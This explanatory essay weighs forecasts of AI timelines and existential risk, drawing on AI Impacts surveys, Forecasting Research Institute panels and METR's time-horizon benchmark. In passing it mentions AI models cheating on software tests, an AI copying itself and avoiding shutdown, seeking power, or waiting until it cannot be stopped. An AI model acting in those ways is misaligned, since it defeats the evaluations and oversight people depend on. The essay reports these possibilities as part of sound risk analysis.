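Jobs consist of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), they could presumably do every job too. Full automation of labour should therefore come no later than HLMI. Respondents instead put it 75 years later in the 2016 survey, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. AI Impacts assigns its questions at random, so the gap can't come from one kind of researcher answering about tasks and another about jobs.

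Grace and colleagues do not know why the HLMI and automation questions produced different dates. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, which might bring the date forward a little. The automation question also came at the end of a series, just after respondents had estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated.

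Thinking about real jobs may have reminded respondents of obstacles they overlooked when asked about "tasks", in which case the later date is the better considered one. Or it may have made them focus on a single occupation that is hard to automate. The researchers also asked respondents what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own field had covered during their career. Projecting forward at the same rate gave a median of 19 years, close to the HLMI answer and far from the 93 years for full automation. But that projection is also based on respondents' guesses, so it is a weak check on their other answers.

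The date for full automation would be unstable even without this puzzle, because the combined curve rises so slowly. The HLMI curve takes 20 years to climb from 10% to 50%, while the full automation curve reaches 10% in 2037 and takes another 79 years to reach 50%. At those average rates, if all the estimates rose by five percentage points, the 50% date would be two and a half years earlier for HLMI and about ten years earlier for full automation.

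A 69-year gap between two descriptions of nearly the same thing means that many respondents had no settled forecast and produced one when asked, influenced by the wording. For a longtermist considering the century after 2023, the gap matters little, because both curves pass 50% within that century and choosing between them changes the chance of arrival by less than a factor of two. For someone who counts only people alive today, the choice could decide whether to prioritise existential risk. The 2024 dates are 18 and 74 years after the survey. On the rough formula used above, people now alive would lose an average of 24 years of life each from a catastrophe in 18 years, and less than three months each from one in 74 years.

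Writers who quote only the earlier date, the one for HLMI, leave out the answers to the automation question. AI Impacts acknowledged this omission in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), which described its headline HLMI date as "biasedly not including data" from that question.

### How likely do researchers think catastrophe is?

AI Impacts asks about catastrophe in four ways. It asks every respondent to assume HLMI will exist and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". It also asks most of them one of three direct questions about the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. These are the results for 2023.

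| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, if HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 51% |

The mean is much higher than the median because a few high answers raise it. The mean answer to the direct question with no time limit was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which also put a version of the question to an audience at Harvard. If ten people answered 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%, the median, halfway along the list, would be 5%. The mean would be 16.4%, and almost half of it would come from the last person. Without that person, the mean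 would fall to 9.3% and the median would stay at 5%.

The median describes a typical researcher's view. The mean is better for calculating expected value if each respondent is equally likely to be right, because it gives weight to the possibility that the pessimists are correct. But it also depends heavily on a few extreme answers, which may be the least carefully considered.

Some of the answers are hard to reconcile, and the blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called the survey "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions". Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances might cause a catastrophe, so it should be no more likely than all the ways together, but respondents gave it a higher median probability in both 2022 and 2023. The mean estimate for catastrophe was 9% when people had to divide 100% among five outcomes, compared with 16.2% when they gave a single number.

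Many respondents also seem uncertain whether HLMI would go very well or very badly. In the 2023 survey, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, yet almost half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

The median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024 mostly because people gave round numbers, not because their concern doubled. They tend to answer 5% or 10% and seldom anything in between, so the median moves from 5% to 10% once more than half of them answer 10% or more. Across the three direct questions, that share rose from about 47% to 51%. The mean for the question with no time limit rose by only about two percentage points.

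### Who chooses to answer?

Nine out of ten people invited in 2024 did not reply. If worried researchers are more likely to answer, the results will exaggerate how worried the field is. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace responds that the 2023 invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress, without mentioning risk. AI Impacts also offers participants about $50 each to attract people with no special interest in the subject. About 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the final page, so hardly anyone quit because of the questions about extinction.

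Grace accepts that people who work on AI safety probably answer more often, but only 10.3% of respondents called the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest. Even if all of those respondents gave at least 10% on the direct question with no time limit, excluding them would lower the share giving 10% or more only from 47% to about 41%. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else.

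This is good evidence that a group of committed activists did not produce the result. A milder bias is harder to exclude, because a researcher who finds the subject silly may delete the email. AI Impacts asked people who declined in 2024 why they had done so. Two of the twelve who replied were partly trying to avoid effects they expected such research to have, such as support for slowing AI. Differences in response rates between groups skew the results in both directions. Women were about a third less likely to answer than average and expected less extreme outcomes. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to answer, but they expected HLMI sooner and gave higher risks.

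In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated how much uneven response rates could skew the results. If researchers worried about risk were three times as likely to answer as the others, he said, the share among all the researchers who see at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe would be about 20%, not the roughly 40% found in the survey.

The same correction works for other figures. The ratio of worried to unworried researchers among everyone invited is the share of worried respondents divided by the share of unworried ones, then divided by how many times more likely the worried are to respond. The table applies this to two of the survey's figures: the 58% who in 2023 gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and the 51% who in 2024 gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance.

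| How many times likelier the worried are to answer | True share giving 5% or more | True share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 58% | 51% |
| 1.5 | 48% | 41% |
| 3 | 32% | 26% |
| 10 | 12% | 9% |

AI Impacts argues convincingly that response bias in the 2023 survey was not massive, but even a small bias could change the headline result, a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome. If researchers who gave 5% or more were only 1.4 times as likely to answer as those who gave less, the true median was below 5%. The finding that a sizeable minority of researchers are worried is much more robust. It would hold under a threefold bias, and a small minority would remain even under a tenfold one.

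The response rate is ordinary. Grace cites a 2003 analysis that expected a response rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people, and a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues that got a 4% response. But the opinions of most researchers are still unknown, and the response rate has fallen in each of the last two surveys.

### Do the questions lead people on?

In January 2024 newspapers reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* replied that the survey may have been biased towards an alarmist view. The questions themselves could be one source of bias. A researcher who has never thought about human extinction sees it given as an example of an extremely bad outcome, then has to estimate how likely such an outcome is.

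Grace points out that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. AI Impacts also tests its questions on people who explain aloud how they understand them, and it varies the wording to see whether the answers change. These precautions are sensible, but all four questions about catastrophe mention extinction, so comparing them cannot show how mentioning it affects the answers.

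An open question avoids this problem. Portfolio cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two results don't conflict, because someone can give a catastrophe a 10% chance and still worry more about something else. Together, they suggest that few researchers think of existential risk first unless someone raises it.

AI Impacts' own questions about concern produced similar results. In 2024, 83% of respondents thought that AI making it easy to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 46% thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. The 2023 survey also asked how likely some leading AI systems were to have each of eleven traits by 2043. The median respondent gave less than an even chance to only one, taking actions to gain power, which is central to Carlsmith's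 argument for expecting a catastrophe.

The wording also leaves unclear what kind of catastrophe respondents have in mind. Grace says that "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" may cover quite different fears, and that some evidence suggests literal extinction accounts for a small part of the probability. Newspapers that report the figure as a chance of extinction therefore claim more than the survey shows. The distinction matters most to those who count only people alive today, because they cannot count people who lose power as deaths when calculating lives saved.

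### What does a researcher mean by 5%?

AI researchers know how to build AI systems, but they may lack general forecasting skill and knowledge of the other factors that shape AI's future, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. Some may also have a weak grasp of the arguments about AI's dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many experts highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. Grace adds that individual forecasts vary so much that most must be fairly inaccurate.

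Averaging many guesses can still give a good estimate if some are too high and others too low, but it does not remove errors that everyone shares, such as the effect of a question's wording. Some projects, including the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, also consult people with a measured record of accurate forecasts, whom surveys of conference authors do not seek out.

Some experts prefer not to estimate the risk. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises a Swedish newspaper's questionnaire to 50 Nordic researchers and other experts. Three mathematics professors put the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2050 at 60% to 80%. Others thought it low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to make an estimate. Grace responds to this kind of objection by arguing that policy already rests on guesses, since anyone deciding whether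 to regulate a technology has to assume something about its benefits and harms. She thinks it is better to hear many informed guesses than to rely on the decision-maker's unstated ones. She also says that the figures are rough and justify closer study more than action based on the exact numbers.

People who rarely work with small probabilities may write 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out" rather than as an estimate, and would accept 0.1% or 0.001% as readily. Grace discusses an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023) that supports this. They gave people examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were almost a million times lower than when people were simply asked for a percentage. A similar reduction would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

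Grace doubts that this explains her results. Someone who believes the risk is tiny and wants to write a whole number would put 0% or 1%. Many respondents gave 10%, 20% or more, and it would be odd if they meant what they wrote while those who put 5% did not. If people had mistaken a tiny risk for a moderate one, respondents who had thought a lot about the subject should have given lower numbers, but theirs were similar or slightly higher. She notes that, as far as she knows, nobody has repeated the experiment, and that it does not show which format gives better answers.

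Her argument makes it unlikely that most respondents meant one in a million, but it is much weaker against the suggestion that 5% means anything from 1% to 10%. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome in 2016. The median was still 5% in 2022 and 2023, although by then ChatGPT had appeared and researchers had brought their date for HLMI forward by 14 years. Opinion may have been that stable, but people who wanted to express moderate concern without much calculation would also be likely to choose 5%. Respondents who had hardly considered the matter gave the same median, which fits this explanation too. That result helps to show that activists did not distort the survey, but it also shows that many of the answers took little thought.

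### What can the numbers support?

The surveys show that some people who understand AI do worry about an existential catastrophe. In 2024 about 760 published AI researchers put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. Even if everyone who didn't respond thinks the risk is zero, that is roughly 4% of everyone AI Impacts invited. Other teams have found similar concern with different wording. In a 2022 survey of people who publish in computational linguistics, which Grace and colleagues cite, 36% agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

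The surveys cannot supply a probability to put into the formulas. If $1 billion removes a hundredth of the risk, saving a life costs about $250 at the median estimate of 5% and about $77 at the mean of 16.2%. Both are far cheaper than GiveWell's charities, but at Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1% the charities save lives for less. The choice between median and mean therefore matters less than whether the researchers who wrote 5% had good grounds for rejecting 0.1%, which their answers do not show. The survey figures also include disempowerment as well as death, so they are too high for estimating the cost per life saved.

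The respondents also disagree about policy. In 2024, 34% said faster AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and another 34% said slower progress would. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Opinion may have shifted since 2024, but a different question or a different group of researchers could also explain the difference.

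The answers are much clearer on whether to give AI risk more attention. In 2023, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. AI Impacts defined this research broadly, as work aimed mainly at reducing any potential risk from AI, so the 70% includes people whose concern is misinformation or bias.

Support for putting existential risk first is much weaker. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts described to respondents an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. More than half called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. They did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than those other problems, and AI Impacts did not ask them to compare it with malaria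 or pandemics.

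## How do forecasting panels differ from the researchers, and who has been more accurate?

Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within a few years. As a group, they rate the danger from AI much lower than AI researchers do. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a non-profit whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, has spent several years comparing superforecasters with experts and trying to find out why the two groups disagree.

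### The persuasion tournament

FRI's first large comparison was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and similar dangers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how it worked. Participants first made forecasts alone, then revised them as they debated the questions online, first with fellow experts or fellow superforecasters and then in mixed groups. FRI offered bonuses to people who both wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. It wanted to test whether skill at predicting other people's answers is an early sign of reliability about distant events.

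The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. They disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Extinction here meant a world population below 5,000, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out, so an AI takeover that left a million people alive would not count. We should therefore expect lower figures than the medians of 5% to 10% in AI Impacts' surveys, which also cover disempowerment.

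Superforecasters still thought AI was the most likely cause of extinction. Their median estimates were 0.074% for nuclear war and 0.01% for engineered pathogens, whereas Ord thinks engineered pandemics are a much greater existential risk than nuclear war.

Months of argument changed few minds, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if people were weighing the evidence methodically. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when the outcome was unlikely to embarrass them. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. But someone who expects AI to become dangerous in the 2040s would have no reason to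 make unusual forecasts about 2024.

Some participants gave more ordinary explanations in comments on FRI's announcement. They described slow written exchanges with anonymous teammates, and one had forgotten the details of a question by the time anyone replied. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

The experts may also have been unrepresentative of their fields. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, so the experts' 3% median may partly reflect the views of a community that already took AI risk seriously.

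### Where the disagreement comes from

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and asked them to work out why. It published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The eleven sceptics included nine superforecasters. The eleven worried participants were experts recommended by people in effective altruism, including staff of the study's funder, Open Philanthropy. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

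The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. This small convergence had little to do with persuasion. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said it was because policymakers and the public had become more attentive after the release of GPT-4.

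Of the four factors, the groups disagreed on *C*, the conditional risk, and agreed on *A*, the chance that powerful AI arrives. FRI defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the median worried participant 88%. Each group could also summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. Dividing each group's final estimate by its chance of arrival gives a conditional risk of about 23% for the worried group and 0.13% for the sceptics. Dividing one median by another is rough, but the gap of about 170 times is too large for that to matter.

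The groups did disagree about timing under a stronger definition of "advanced AI". FRI asked when AI would have at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

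These differences reflected broader assumptions about how the world works. The sceptics tended to assume that it changes slowly. The worried participants started from the fact that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. They also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated.

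FRI asked both groups to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. FRI calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

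Even a question that matters a great deal to one person may do little to settle an argument. In one of FRI's illustrations, a worried participant puts the risk at 25% and considers an event with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it does not, her estimate rises to 29.7%, so she will most likely end up slightly more worried. Weighted by their chances, the two figures must average 25%, because if she expected the answer to lower her estimate, she should have lowered it already.

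The groups' forecasts were much closer when FRI asked about the next thousand years and included a broader set of outcomes from AI, such as the loss of half the population or very low human well-being. The sceptics put the chance of at least one such outcome at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Several sceptics objected to the idea that they were unconcerned, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

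### What the gap means for a donor

For someone who counts only people alive today, whether AI risk is the top priority can depend on which group's forecasts they use. The table uses the earlier guess that $1 billion removes a hundredth of the risk, and the assumption that a catastrophe would kill everyone.

| Whose estimate | Risk from AI by 2100 | Cost per expected life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group, 2023 | 20% | $63 |
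| AI experts, 2022 tournament | 3% | $417 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.38% | $3,300 |
| Sceptics, 2023 | 0.12% | $10,400 |
| GiveWell charities | – | $3,500–5,500 |

Under the superforecasters' estimate, work to reduce AI risk is almost level with the best global health charities in cost-effectiveness. This comparison leaves out AI disasters that kill many people without causing extinction, so it somewhat understates the value of AI work.

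The gap matters less to someone who counts future generations. Even the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% is slightly above the 0.1% that Greaves and MacAskill use, so using it would not weaken their calculation. Using it would also not answer Thorstad's objection that humanity must survive later dangers too.

### A panel that forecasts every month

In June 2025, FRI began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project that regularly surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include economists, policy specialists and staff of AI companies as well as computer scientists. Asking the same people repeatedly lets FRI see how their views change and, eventually, who was right.

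The survey of April and May 2026 asked about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the definition, which requires a commercially available AI system to meet two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
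- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

The 2050 date therefore leaves out the 20% chance that most panelists will not agree by 2100. Multiplying by 0.8 to account for this gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% sometime in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of separate answers.

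LEAP's demanding definition of AGI does not explain why its date is later than AI Impacts' 2042 date for HLMI, because HLMI covers physical tasks as well. The gap may arise partly because LEAP's panel includes many people outside computer science, because most panelists might take some time to agree that AGI had arrived, and because FRI and AI Impacts combine answers differently.

LEAP's experts and superforecasters raised their forecasts of AI's impact between summer 2025 and spring 2026. FRI asked them to rate that impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the two groups roughly halved in nine months.

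In the next wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panelists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the experts' estimate as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Someone could accept both figures and still worry about what AI might do after 2050.

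### A share of votes is not a probability

In LEAP's first report, in November 2025, FRI misdescribed one of its most striking results. FRI had given panelists three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks, while in the "slow" one it is a useful assistant. FRI asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario, which FRI reported as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen.

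A small example shows the difference. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 10% chance. She thinks that if it happens, 80% of panelists will recognise it, and that if it doesn't, 20% will choose "rapid" anyway. The share she should expect on average is

0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 26%

She would answer 26%, although her probability for rapid progress is only 10%.

The answer can also understate a forecaster's probability. Suppose another forecaster sees a 40% chance that rapid progress will be so obvious that every panelist chooses it, and a 60% chance that none will. If he reports the average share, he answers 40%, which happens to match his probability. If he reports the share he considers most likely, he answers 0%. Nobody can work out either forecaster's probability from the answer alone.

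After users of an effective altruism forum pointed this out, FRI corrected its report in December 2025 to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The blogger titotal, one of the critics, explained the problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

Critics also complained that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, including robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. A commenter on titotal's post noted that a Morgan Stanley analyst known for his optimism about robots expected a general household robot to take about another decade. A member of FRI's team replied that panelists who expected less could still choose "slow" as the best match. That is reasonable, but it means the 28% average for the slow scenario is weak evidence of how many panelists expect AI to stall.

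FRI avoided the main error in its 2026 question about AGI by asking for a probability directly. But panelists were estimating the probability that most of them will agree AGI exists, which might differ from the probability that it does.

### Who has been more accurate?

By September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions in its 2022 tournament. Four were about AI: scores on three benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and the year AI would first reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes, as reported in FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

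| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many academic subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so than experts. But across all 38 questions, their accuracy was nearly identical, because the experts' greater confidence in new technology made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate elsewhere. For example, they expected devices to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

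Individual forecasters in both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but they did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extrapolating the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat trend extrapolation. The simple rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

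LEAP's early forecasts also look too low. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI model would score 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while earlier models had together solved three, with no single model solving more than one. The forecast was clearly too low, but the difference between the 14% forecast for 2026 and GPT-5.2's 33% is only about three problems.

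In spring 2026, the panel's short-term forecasts were still cautious. Experts and superforecasters expected AI models to complete software tasks of about three and a half hours, at an 80% success rate, by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR announced a model that could manage three hours and six minutes.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, reaches a similar conclusion about the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. He says the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, and admits that his own forecasts were too low. His comparison favours people who predict fast progress, because it covers a period when progress was fast. Eighteen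 months is also too short to test most forecasts of AGI.

Different forecasters did best in an earlier experiment. From 2021 to 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt compared forecasts of benchmark scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters underestimated progress the most, and continued to do so in the second year, after machine-learning researchers had improved. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, were the best calibrated, meaning that their probabilities most closely matched how often the predicted outcomes occurred.

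Metaculus forecasters expect AGI much sooner than LEAP does. In July 2026, the site's list of AGI questions showed a median of August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. Metaculus defines each by a list of tests. Those for general AI include assembling a model car and holding a long conversation in which judges try to tell the system from a human. A system could pass these tests without outperforming top professionals in every office job, which partly explains the 18-year gap between Metaculus and LEAP.

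In 2020, the Metaculus median for general AI was about fifty years away. According to Todd's 2025 review of forecasts, it had dropped to 2031 by the end of 2024. It has hardly moved since. Metaculus has forecast benchmark results well one or two years ahead, which is some reason to take its dates seriously. But its median moved by decades within five years, so the earlier forecast had no firm basis, and the current one may not have one either.

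### Does accuracy on benchmarks tell us who is right about extinction?

So far, forecasters' accuracy has been of little help in judging whose estimates of long-term risks to trust. FRI compared people's accuracy in the 2022 tournament with their estimates of these risks and found correlations close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others. People who were better at predicting other participants' forecasts did give lower risks, but that shows only that they understood their fellow forecasters. Someone with typical views can do well at this simply by assuming that others agree.

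Tetlock's usual method is to define an event precisely, set a deadline and wait to see whether it happens. Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that this is a poor way to test a forecast that everyone will die. Even humanity's survival would not settle the matter. Suppose someone thinks the sceptics' 0.12% and the worried group's 20% are equally likely to be right. If 2100 arrives without a catastrophe, that person should be only about 56% confident in the sceptics, because the worried group also thought survival was much more likely than not.

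FRI is trying to get around this by forecasting smaller disasters as well. In September 2026, it launched a dashboard on which several AI models estimate the chance of AI causing death tolls ranging from a thousand people to a tenth of the world's population. Harford reports that the models put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. He thinks we might learn something about larger disasters from smaller ones, since we can observe the smaller ones. This works best for dangers that grow gradually. An AI system that waited until it could not be stopped might cause no small disasters first. A series of small disasters might also frighten governments into preventing a large one.

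Superforecasters' mistakes about AI progress don't necessarily mean that they also underestimate the danger. In the 2023 study, the sceptics already expected powerful AI by 2100, and the participants found that most questions about AI capabilities or near-term economic effects would hardly change their estimates of the risk. Faster benchmark progress is good evidence against long timelines, but much weaker evidence about whether AI systems will acquire dangerous goals or whether people will be able to stop them.

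AI timelines could still matter to the sceptics, who spread their 30% chance of severe harm over a thousand years and did not expect AI to displace humans as the main force in the world until 2450. If that displacement happened this century, some of the harm they feared would presumably come sooner. How much of it would come sooner depends on whether the danger lies in the transition or in the centuries of living with powerful AI afterwards.

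## What do measured trends and timeline models establish?

Surveys and panels record what people expect. Forecasters can instead measure how fast AI is improving and extend the trend. Critics can then see how the forecast date was calculated and change the parts they doubt.

To build a timeline this way, a forecaster chooses a measure of progress, fits a trend to its past values and decides what value would count as advanced AI. The forecaster then adds corrections, for instance because AI might speed up AI research, or because jobs are harder than tests. Data directly constrain only the trend, and even the trend depends on which years the forecaster includes.

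### From brains to tasks

For several years the most influential timeline model was Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors", from 2020. Cotra used estimates of the human brain's computing capacity to judge how much computing power transformative AI would need, then projected when that much would be available. Her median was 2052, the date that Alexander cited. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than she had assumed. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review from the research organisation RAND, analyses that use newer trends in such models give dates of about 2030. In 2023 Tom Davidson added a feedback loop, in which AI systems do a growing share of AI research. Under many assumptions in his model, AI goes from slightly speeding up research to being able to replace the researchers in only a few years.

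These models use measurable quantities, such as the price of computing power. But no measurement links the brain's computing capacity to what a machine of similar capacity could do, and the date they predict depends on that link. Many forecasters now prefer tests of what AI systems can do. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has called one of these tests the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI, as its critic Nathan Witkin reports in *Against the METR graph*.

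### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon measure. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR first times people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed. AI models then attempt the same tasks, six times each, and METR checks the runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

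chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵇ)

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

The horizon measures task difficulty by how long people take, and models usually finish several times faster. A model also doesn't have even odds on every task at its horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

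The table gives rounded estimates for leading models. Most come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The figure for Opus 4.5 is from the RAND review, and the last two are from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
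| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | nearly 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11 to over 270 hours |

Going from four minutes to 12 hours in 35 months takes about seven and a half doublings, or one every 4.7 months. In METR (2026), the January post that introduced the current set of tasks, the doubling time depends on where the trend starts. It is 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

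The most recent estimates are the least certain. Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The horizon has doubled every 5.6 months since GPT-4 if the true figure is 5 hours, and every 3.5 months if it is 66 hours. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. Only five of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, so METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It had added longer tasks in January, but in a February progress report it already called the new set nearly saturated (METR 2026).

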